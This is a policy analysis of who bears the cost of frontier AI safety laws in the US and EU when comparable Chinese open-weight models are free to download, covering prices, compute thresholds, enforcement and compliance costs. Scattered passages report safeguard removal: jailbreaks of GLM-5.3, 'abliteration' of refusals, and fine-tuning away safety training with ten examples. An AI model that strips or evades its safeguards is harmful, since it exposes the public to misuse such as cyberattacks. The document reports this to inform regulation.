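# Who bears the cost of frontier AI rules when foreign open-weight models are free to download

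## The rules, the free models and the parties who might pay

Frontier AI rules are safety duties on the developers of the most capable general AI models. A developer may have to publish a safety framework, test a model before release, report serious incidents, admit outside auditors or submit to a government review. Some duties are law and others are voluntary. Each one costs money, takes staff time or causes delay. The developer pays first, but it may recover the money from its customers, take it out of profit, or lose business to a rival without the same expense.

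In 2026 that rival was often a free download. OpenAI, the US maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On 16 June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2, which anyone with enough hardware can copy and run. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the two models at a similar overall level. It was published by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. So a US laboratory tests, documents and prepares for audits, and about six months later any company in the same city with enough hardware can run a comparable Chinese model without permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews certain closed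 models for cyber risk, has so far left out open ones.

### Why nobody can take published weights back

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. GPT-5.2 was one in December 2025 but no longer was by the following summer. Such a model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets during training and which determine how the model responds. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports 671 billion parameters for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which Moonshot AI launched in July 2026.

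The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the model, usually through an API, which lets the customer's software send text and receive an answer. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download. It doesn't have to post the training data or code, so some engineers refuse to call such models open source.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. If OpenAI finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can correct the fault for every customer at once, close an account, or add a filter that blocks certain requests. Z.ai can post a better version of GLM-5.2 but cannot delete the copies that other people hold. A developer's last chance to control all copies of an open model is just before release, and Z.ai seems to have used that chance with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good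 at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening. Z.ai then published the weights.

It is unclear how much those two weeks achieved. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so a reader may want a second opinion. CAISI, which sells nothing but whose mandate includes promoting US dominance in technical standards, also found gaps in the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks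 on a browser component step by step. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether, a procedure known as abliteration.

Michael Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that the alarm about open models is overdone. Would-be biological attackers still need laboratories, materials and practical skill, he says, and closed models can give much of the same textual help. He adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever Washington does to American developers. That last point is an argument against restricting open models, but in making it he also concedes that publication is permanent.

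### Free to obtain, costly to run

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 for free from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but had to run it on expensive cloud servers fitted with Nvidia's high-end chips. Kimi K3 needs even more hardware, since at one byte per parameter its weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single chip holds.

Most companies therefore leave the hardware to a host, a firm that runs a model and sells access to it. Hosts bill by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Any host can load the same file onto the same rented chips, so competition ties the price of an open-weight model to the cost of renting the chips, as Taboga notes of DeepSeek R1. In mid-2026, GLM-5.2 sold for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

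Posted prices can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens on the same task. Kimi K3 charged $15 per million output tokens, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's price. But on one standard set of evaluations it produced about 130 million output tokens, against a median of about 63 million for other models. The full run cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of only 29 percent. Kimi K3 also answered at less than half the speed. GLM-5.2, a weaker model, finished the set for $712, about a fifth of what GPT-5.6 Sol cost.

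The hosts can sell so cheaply because they pay a model's marginal costs but not its fixed costs. A fixed cost does not change with the amount sold, while a marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit, here usually a million tokens. Training is a fixed cost. Taboga cites an estimate of $79 million in computing for GPT-4, and a figure of $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek's base model, which DeepSeek reported itself and outside analysts have questioned. Chips and electricity for answering requests are marginal costs. When a laboratory publishes its weights, others can run the model without paying for its training. A host of GLM-5.2 therefore has no training bill to recover, whereas OpenAI has one, plus the cost of safety duties.

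Those duties also impose both fixed and marginal costs. An audit costs about the same however much the developer sells, while a filter that screens every request adds to the cost of each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that documents and audits cost a developer $10 million a year. For a developer that sells 100 trillion tokens a year, that is ten cents per million tokens, which a buyer would hardly notice beside a $30 price. For a small newcomer that sells one trillion, it is $10 per million, more than twice GLM-5.2's output price.

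### How far behind the free models were

The question of who pays would matter little if the free models were poor, but at least in cybersecurity they are close to the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a measurement for the research group Epoch AI dated 16 October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry took GLM-5.3's score and looked up when a closed model first reached it.

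That figure covers hacking skill only. CAISI's July 2026 assessment implies a lag of six months in general capability, the interval between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points on its index of overall capability, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. CAISI's spring test of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a lag of eight months, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking in July and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

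Some of this spread comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and GPT-5.5 at 96. On a public mathematics competition, they scored 99 and 100. Tests on which all the models do well cannot show much of a gap. CAISI also keeps an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes from separate data that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that a careless host can make an open model look worse than it is.

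Who bears the cost depends on whether the cheaper model can do the job. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads, told the Associated Press that more than 90 percent of people don't need Anthropic's best models, in a story ABC News ran as *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). He is only one satisfied customer, and his percentage is a guess. A company that summarises documents can probably manage with last winter's capability, while one that hunts for rare software flaws probably cannot. The first company could therefore switch to a cheaper model if a regulated developer raised its price.

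### The chain from training to harm

Several parties stand between the laboratory that trains a model and the person the model might hurt, and a rule on the laboratory can impose costs on any of them.

The first party that might pay is the regulated developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that the rules bind in law or in practice. The second is the new developer, which wants to train a competing model but has little revenue yet. The third is the host. Developers of closed models generally host their own models or license a large cloud company to do so, while independent firms such as Together and Fireworks host Chinese open-weight models that they did not help train.

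Application startups build products on top of models. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Frank quotes its reasoning, which was to shift work to cheaper models where the evidence allows and use the savings "to make the business work". Deployers use a model in their own products or operations. One is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which told reporters that it was switching to Chinese models to trim costs. A startup like Lindy is also a deployer, but its whole business rests on the model, so it makes sense to follow it separately. Users are the people who type the requests or work with the results.

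The last party is people who never chose a model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers there used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Such attacks put anyone with a browser at risk.

| Party | What a safety rule could cost it |
|---|---|
| Regulated developer | Staff, testing and auditors' fees, and sales lost while a release waits |
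| New developer | The same fixed work spread over far fewer sales, or a decision not to start |
| Host | Screening and record-keeping, if the rule reaches the models it serves |
| Application startup | Dearer closed models, or the labour of moving to a free one and checking it |
| Deployer | Higher bills, or safety checks that the model's developer left undone |
| User | Higher subscription prices, or a product that blocks some legitimate requests |
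| Third party | Harm from a model that escaped the rule, if use moves there |

A single company can have several of these roles. Z.ai trains GLM-5.2 and also sells access to it, competing with every host that has downloaded the weights.

### Legal payer and incidence

The legal payer is the party that a rule obliges to act or pay. Incidence is the final division of the cost among all parties, after prices, wages, profits and choices have adjusted. The two can differ a great deal, and payroll tax is an example. In the United States, employers and workers each owe 7.65 percent of most wages towards Social Security and Medicare. If a firm will spend at most $50,000 a year on a job, it can offer a wage of about $46,450 and use the remaining $3,550 to pay its share of the tax. The firm is the legal payer of the $3,550, but the worker bears the cost through a lower wage. If the worker could earn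 $50,000 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay that wage plus $3,825 in tax, and would bear the cost itself.

Economists generally find that workers bear most of the employer's half of the payroll tax. This is because nearly every employer owes the tax, so workers can't avoid the deduction by changing jobs. The burden tends to fall on whoever has the fewest ways to avoid it.

Unlike a payroll tax, frontier AI rules may in practice bind only some suppliers. A deployer that dislikes OpenAI's price can try GLM-5.2 on a host's servers the same afternoon. That alternative limits pass-through, the part of a cost increase that shows up in the price, and makes the regulated developer or its investors more likely to absorb the cost. It is a poor alternative for customers who need the best model available, so they are the most likely to pay more.

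A safety duty also differs from a tax because its benefit depends on which product people use. The employer's $3,550 reaches the government whichever side bears it, but an audit of GPT-5.2 protects the public only while people use GPT-5.2. When a customer switches to a model that nobody had to audit, which economists call leakage, the developer's audit costs as much as before but covers less of people's AI use. Some of the burden then shifts to the Firefox user as a risk that no one is billed for.

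## Which rules apply to a foreign model whose weights are public

Suppose an insurer in New York downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own servers, while the model's developer, Z.ai, has no office, staff or bank account in the United States. A safety rule applies on paper if its wording covers Z.ai, the model or the insurer. It applies in practice only if a regulator can also enforce it against the covered party, for example by collecting a fine or closing off a market. Most American rules of 2025 and 2026 probably don't cover GLM-5.2 even on paper, because their drafters had very large training runs or closed models in mind. The European Union's AI Act covers many more models, but the European Commission would still need a way to enforce it against a laboratory in Beijing.

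### Two thresholds in three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share a template, and their definitions and thresholds match closely, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Californian text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is therefore a fair guide to the scope of all three.

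A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after the main training run, count towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its parent and sister companies together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

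Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not punish safety staff who warn of dangers. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that its model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must summarise its risk assessments at each release and, normally every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

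Only large frontier developers face fines. California's attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, so a laboratory that passes the compute test but has modest revenue has duties under SB 53 but can't be fined for breaching them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, treats SB 53 as covering only companies that pass both the compute and revenue tests. That misreads the law's text but is close to how the law is enforced.

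Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes several ways in which New York's law is stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has happened, and a repeat violation can bring a $3 million penalty. Large frontier developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services, name their main owners, and pay a share of the department's costs for running the scheme. If a foreign laboratory never registers, the other developers would have to cover its share.

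Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Unlike California and New York, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed it before the bills became law, according to CSIS.

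SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits posting weights on Hugging Face. An American company that passes both thresholds and gives its model away must provide California with the same documents as one that sells access. But the law places duties only on developers. Together and Fireworks deploy models in the ordinary sense, but they have no duties under the law when they serve a model that another company trained. CSIS finds the same limit in RAISE.

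*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends the approach of the three laws. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The argument is stronger for closed models than for open ones, because much of what a developer publicly promises in its framework concerns the time after release, when a developer that has published its weights can do little.

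### Whether any Chinese developer meets both tests

No public evidence shows a Chinese developer meeting both tests. The compute test is the harder one to pass, and a rough calculation for DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, shows why. Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the American threshold. DeepSeek gave R1 more training after that, but far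 less than thirty times as much.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, made the same point in October. It noted that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though CAISI had found them far more vulnerable than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get past a model's safeguards.

Developers have since trained larger models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database held three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. None of them is Chinese. About fifteen more models lay between 10^25 and 10^26. The list rests on outside estimates, and companies seldom publish their training compute, so a model missing from it may still exceed 10^26. At least one model from Google or Anthropic has probably done so.

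The list also predates Kimi K3, which has about four times as many parameters as V3. Whether K3 reached the threshold of 10^26 operations depends on numbers that outsiders would have to guess. If it used 150 billion parameters to process each token, a figure chosen only for illustration, Moonshot would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than seven times V3's total. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). That suggests, but doesn't prove, that K3's training stayed below the threshold.

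Chinese developers' duties would depend partly on their revenue. Alibaba, the retail and cloud computing group that makes the Qwen models, takes in more than $100 billion a year, all of which counts because the revenue test includes affiliates. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be a large frontier developer under all three state laws. Moonshot and Z.ai are far smaller, so even a very large training run might leave them with only the basic duties.

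California officials can't check from the outside whether SB 53 covers a model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Changing the numbers in the definitions still takes a new law, while New York's regulator, according to Gluck, can write rules itself.

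### Why legislators left the gap

California's legislators knew that SB 53 would miss some capable models. Its opening findings list "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. The legislators also acknowledged there that models from such companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

Earlier bills tried to cover more, and CSIS describes how they failed or were narrowed. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have placed duties on companies that run large computing clusters as well as on developers. It would also have covered some fine-tuned models, at a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in computing cost. Developers would have needed the ability to shut down a model and its derivatives completely, which a company that publishes weights cannot do. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying its focus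 on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, if the computing power cost at least $5 million. CSIS attributes that clause to alarm over DeepSeek. Legislators later dropped the clause, and CSIS saw some merit in removing it because a laboratory might build a small, powerful model by another method and avoid the rule.

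Michigan's HB 4668, still at an early stage in mid-2026, sets its thresholds in dollars rather than computing operations. To be covered, a developer would have to spend more than $5 million on computing for the model and more than $100 million on models in total over twelve months. DeepSeek puts the cost of its base model's final training run at $5.6 million, just above the first threshold. Whether the company met the second is much harder to know, because that would depend on the cost of all its earlier experiments.

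### When the developer has no local office

Lower thresholds would formally bring more Chinese models under the state laws, but a state would still have to enforce those laws against someone. SB 53 has no clause that limits it to companies in California. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. GLM-5.2 would meet that condition because the insurer runs it on its own servers in Manhattan, but the duties would still fall on Z.ai, not on the insurer.

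New York's attorney general would then have to persuade a court that it has power over a company whose only link to the state may be a file that someone else downloaded. If she won, she would have to collect the penalty in China, and courts seldom enforce another country's civil penalties. RAISE also lets her ask for a court order. An order to stop distributing the model might remove the official copy from Hugging Face, an American company, but it would not affect the insurer's copy.

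State rules work better against companies that depend on doing business in the state. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the California, New York and Illinois laws could become a national standard in practice, because many frontier companies will probably follow the strictest common version wherever they operate. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, employees and paying customers in these states. Regulators also have a little leverage over a Chinese laboratory that sells access to its model through its own API, because it could lose American customers, but a laboratory that only gives away weights has very little to lose.

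An American company can take Chinese weights, train them further and sell the result without becoming a frontier developer. Fortune reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use", which on its plain wording means computing power used in that person's own training. So a startup that spends 10^23 operations adapting a foreign model would not take on the original developer's duties, however large the original training run was.

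### Federal reviews for closed models only

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, so the federal rules consist of an executive order, an unpublished framework and a set of promises. CSIS traces them to April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House considered requiring companies to submit such models for review before release. In his order of 2 June, President Trump chose a voluntary arrangement instead.

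The companies received the framework under that order in early August. The White House did not publish it, so what is known about its contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. A participating company gives the government a near-final model for a 30-day review before release. During the review, the company limits its employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it.

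Open models are outside the framework. Axios' sources added that an explicit clause keeps it from restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exemption is fairly certain because two newsrooms reported it separately, though they may have spoken to some of the same people.

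The exemption probably does little for Chinese laboratories, which were unlikely to volunteer their models for an American security review anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. In the same article, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

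The exemption lets American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, release open models without a 30-day wait, while OpenAI must either wait or displease the government. Chinese laboratories gain mainly because their closed American rivals release later. A month's delay matters because the best open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

Officials have considered regulating Chinese models through the companies that host them. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered an order that would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hosts such as Together or Fireworks would then have been liable for models they had not trained. Hoefer described limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight, still under negotiation.

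The government already has stronger powers over closed models. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models. Such an order works only if the developer controls who can use the model, and Z.ai gave up that control when it published the weights of GLM-5.2.

The newest federal arrangement applies to companies instead of models. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories did not set dates until early December. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is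 to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

No Chinese company signed the accord. But Nvidia and Meta have published open-weight models, so American open models may get some outside scrutiny through the accord even though the August framework does not cover them. Hosts that serve other companies' models have made no comparable promise.

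### Europe's lower thresholds

The EU's AI Act covers models trained with far less computation than the American laws do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can also generate text, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, though its provider can contest this. By the estimate above, DeepSeek's V3 falls between the two thresholds, so it is general-purpose under the Act but would need three times as much training to reach the upper tier.

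A model's "provider", usually its developer, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. CSIS places the three models above 10^26 and the fifteen or so above 10^25 in the systemic-risk tier.

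The Commission has more room to adjust its rules than California does. CSIS notes that it can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations for the upper tier, so it could do this to a Chinese model that matched frontier performance with little training compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter technology regulation, points out that the Commission can also change the thresholds without a new law.

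Article 53 of the Act partly exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to prepare technical documentation or give information to companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with public weights also does not qualify if its licence restricts commercial use or requires large users to get special permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

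Article 54 of the Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there. The representative deals with the Commission on the provider's behalf. Open-source models are also exempt from this rule unless they pose systemic risk, so the Commission can require a local contact for the largest Chinese models but not for a smaller one such as V3.

A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, published Hunyuan-Large in 2024 under a licence that did not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a European startup builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat the startup as the model's provider. The startup would then have to provide documents about the training of a model it had only downloaded, and it would also be breaking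 the developer's licence. If the developer has not clearly excluded the EU, the developer remains the provider and the startup has only the duties that apply to its own product.

A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For V3 that would be about 10^24 operations, which is itself a large training run. Gomes points out that the modifications that matter most for safety take far less computing power, and cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples for less than $0.20. A person who strips the safeguards from GLM-5.2 would therefore have no obligations under the rules for providers, though other laws may apply to what that person does next.

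The Act lets the Commission fine model providers from 2 August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Alibaba sells goods and cloud services in Europe, so it has business there to lose. A laboratory without European income could ignore a fine for a long time, and withdrawing an open-weight model would not remove the copies already on European servers. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would mainly postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software and leave model providers' main duties unchanged.

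Enforcement is uncertain even for American companies with a lot to lose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents providers have to report. If the reporting duty is that unclear to OpenAI, the Commission can't expect much from a laboratory that has never dealt with the Commission.

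The table compares the regimes across four ways a company might use a model. "Local" means inside the regime's territory, and each entry describes the duties as written.

| Regime | US closed model | US open model | Chinese open model on a local host | Chinese open model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Basic duties above 10^26 operations; full duties and fines if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Same as closed | Same tests for the developer, which no Chinese company is known to meet; nothing for the host | Same tests for the developer; nothing for the company running it |
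| New York RAISE, from January 2027 | Same tests, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs for large developers | Same as closed | As in California | As in California, even though the model operates in New York |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same tests, plus yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | Same as closed | As in California | As in California |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Voluntary 30-day review of the most capable models | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
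| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary audits and controls at the six signatories | Same, if a signatory made the model | No Chinese signatory; no promise from hosts | No promise from anyone |
| EU AI Act | Documentation and copyright duties; evaluation, incident reports and security above 10^25 operations | Lighter duties if the licence is open-source; full duties above 10^25 | Developer owes the same as a US open developer; a company that builds the model into a product can become the provider if the developer excluded the EU | Developer owes the same; the company running it has no provider duties unless it retrains the model heavily |

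## What compliance costs and which costs grow with use

Closed American developers bear most of these duties, while Z.ai and the hosts of its models largely escape them. The effect on prices depends on whether a cost is fixed or marginal, because a cost that rises with every token sold gives the developer a more direct reason to charge more per token.

| Part of the cost | What makes it rise | Type |
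|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and compliance staff | More laws, shorter reporting deadlines | Fixed |
| Dangerous-capability tests | More models, and more capable ones | Fixed per model |
| Outside audits | Deeper audits, or audits of each model | Fixed per year or per model |
| Security of weights | More valuable models, more data centres | Largely fixed |
| Filters and monitoring | More requests | Marginal |
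| Customers lost to refusals | More harmless requests blocked | Marginal |
| Expected liability | Higher penalties, more chances of harm | Mixed |
| Delay before release | More sales missed while the model waits | Grows with the developer's size |

### Paperwork and staff

The official appraisals of SB 53 cover California's own costs and leave out the developers'. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Department of Justice to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. It also expected planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to cost $2.5 million. The committee appraised the July draft, which still contained yearly audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. In September the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the same figures for the final text, although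 that version required developers to send incident reports to a different agency.

Some laws pass the state's costs on to developers. New York charges large developers fees to fund its scheme, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes similar fees in SB 315. California's justice department expected to spend $2 million a year. If a state spent that much and split the bill equally among five developers, each would pay $400,000 a year.

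The most detailed estimates of developers' own paperwork come from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute. Rinehart asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a rule would take. One of the rules, from California's consumer privacy law, requires businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data. The state's economists had estimated 120 hours per business in the first year. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250.

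Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but the experiment is weak evidence for that. The models playing compliance officers had no timesheets to consult, and Rinehart had no measured hours to check their answers against. ChatGPT's range also includes the official figure, so not all the models' estimates suggest that it is too low. The official estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

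Rinehart's other test used a rule closer to frontier regulation than the privacy rule, which could have applied to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with very large models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company, while the three models' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140. But if only five companies had qualified, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each, close to the highest of those estimates.

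All of these compliance costs would be small for a large laboratory. Even 1,140 hours at $148, the consultants' hourly rate that Rinehart uses, comes to about $169,000. One company head quoted in the article guessed that the same rule would cost $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which is still small compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

Some widely quoted compliance costs don't apply to frontier rules. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites a 17 percent overhead on AI systems and nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses. The second figure is for California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements, and the article's examples are laws on hiring software. A 17 percent overhead on a developer with $8 billion in running costs would be $1.4 billion a year, and nothing in SB 53 could plausibly cost that much. According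 to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office estimated compliance at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that estimate is for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. Its drafters wrote only that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Its deadlines give some idea of the staff required. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company can't meet a two-day deadline if it only calls its lawyers after the event, so it needs people watching for incidents all year, even in years when none occur.

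### Testing and audits

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of testing and documenting one model under an early draft of the Act. The organisation assumed that a developer would need two extra research scientists and three extra legal or operations staff for three months, all on San Francisco salaries. It lengthened that period by a third for each tenfold increase in training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated costs of about €640,000 for internal tests, €410,000 for outside tests and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The total of about €1.4 million was 0.07 percent of the estimated €2 billion investment in the model.

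The 0.22 percent figure for GPT-4 understates the relative cost of compliance, because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips against a single model, although a developer uses its chips for many. It put investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, while Taboga cites $79 million for computing. Using the smaller figure raises compliance to more than 1 percent. The estimate for internal tests also includes salaries but not the computing power that testing uses. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, but its basic point that testing costs little compared with training still holds after both corrections.

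Audit prices depend mostly on how much the auditor takes on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a system of outside audits, estimates prices for four levels of audit, "with very high uncertainty". The lowest level costs about $300,000 to $600,000, and auditors might test a model through its API for three weeks and otherwise rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second costs $1 million or more, and auditors spend months reproducing the company's own tests and checking that the tested model is the one on sale. The top two levels need continuous access to the company's systems and could cost several million dollars a year. The proposal describes the third level as very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible.

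*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check a company against its own published framework, which suggests an audit closer to the first or second level than the third. The law also sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, and a company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before its first audit is due. A developer with a vague framework would probably pay less for its audit than one that made precise promises, which gives developers a reason to keep their published commitments vague even though the law depends on them.

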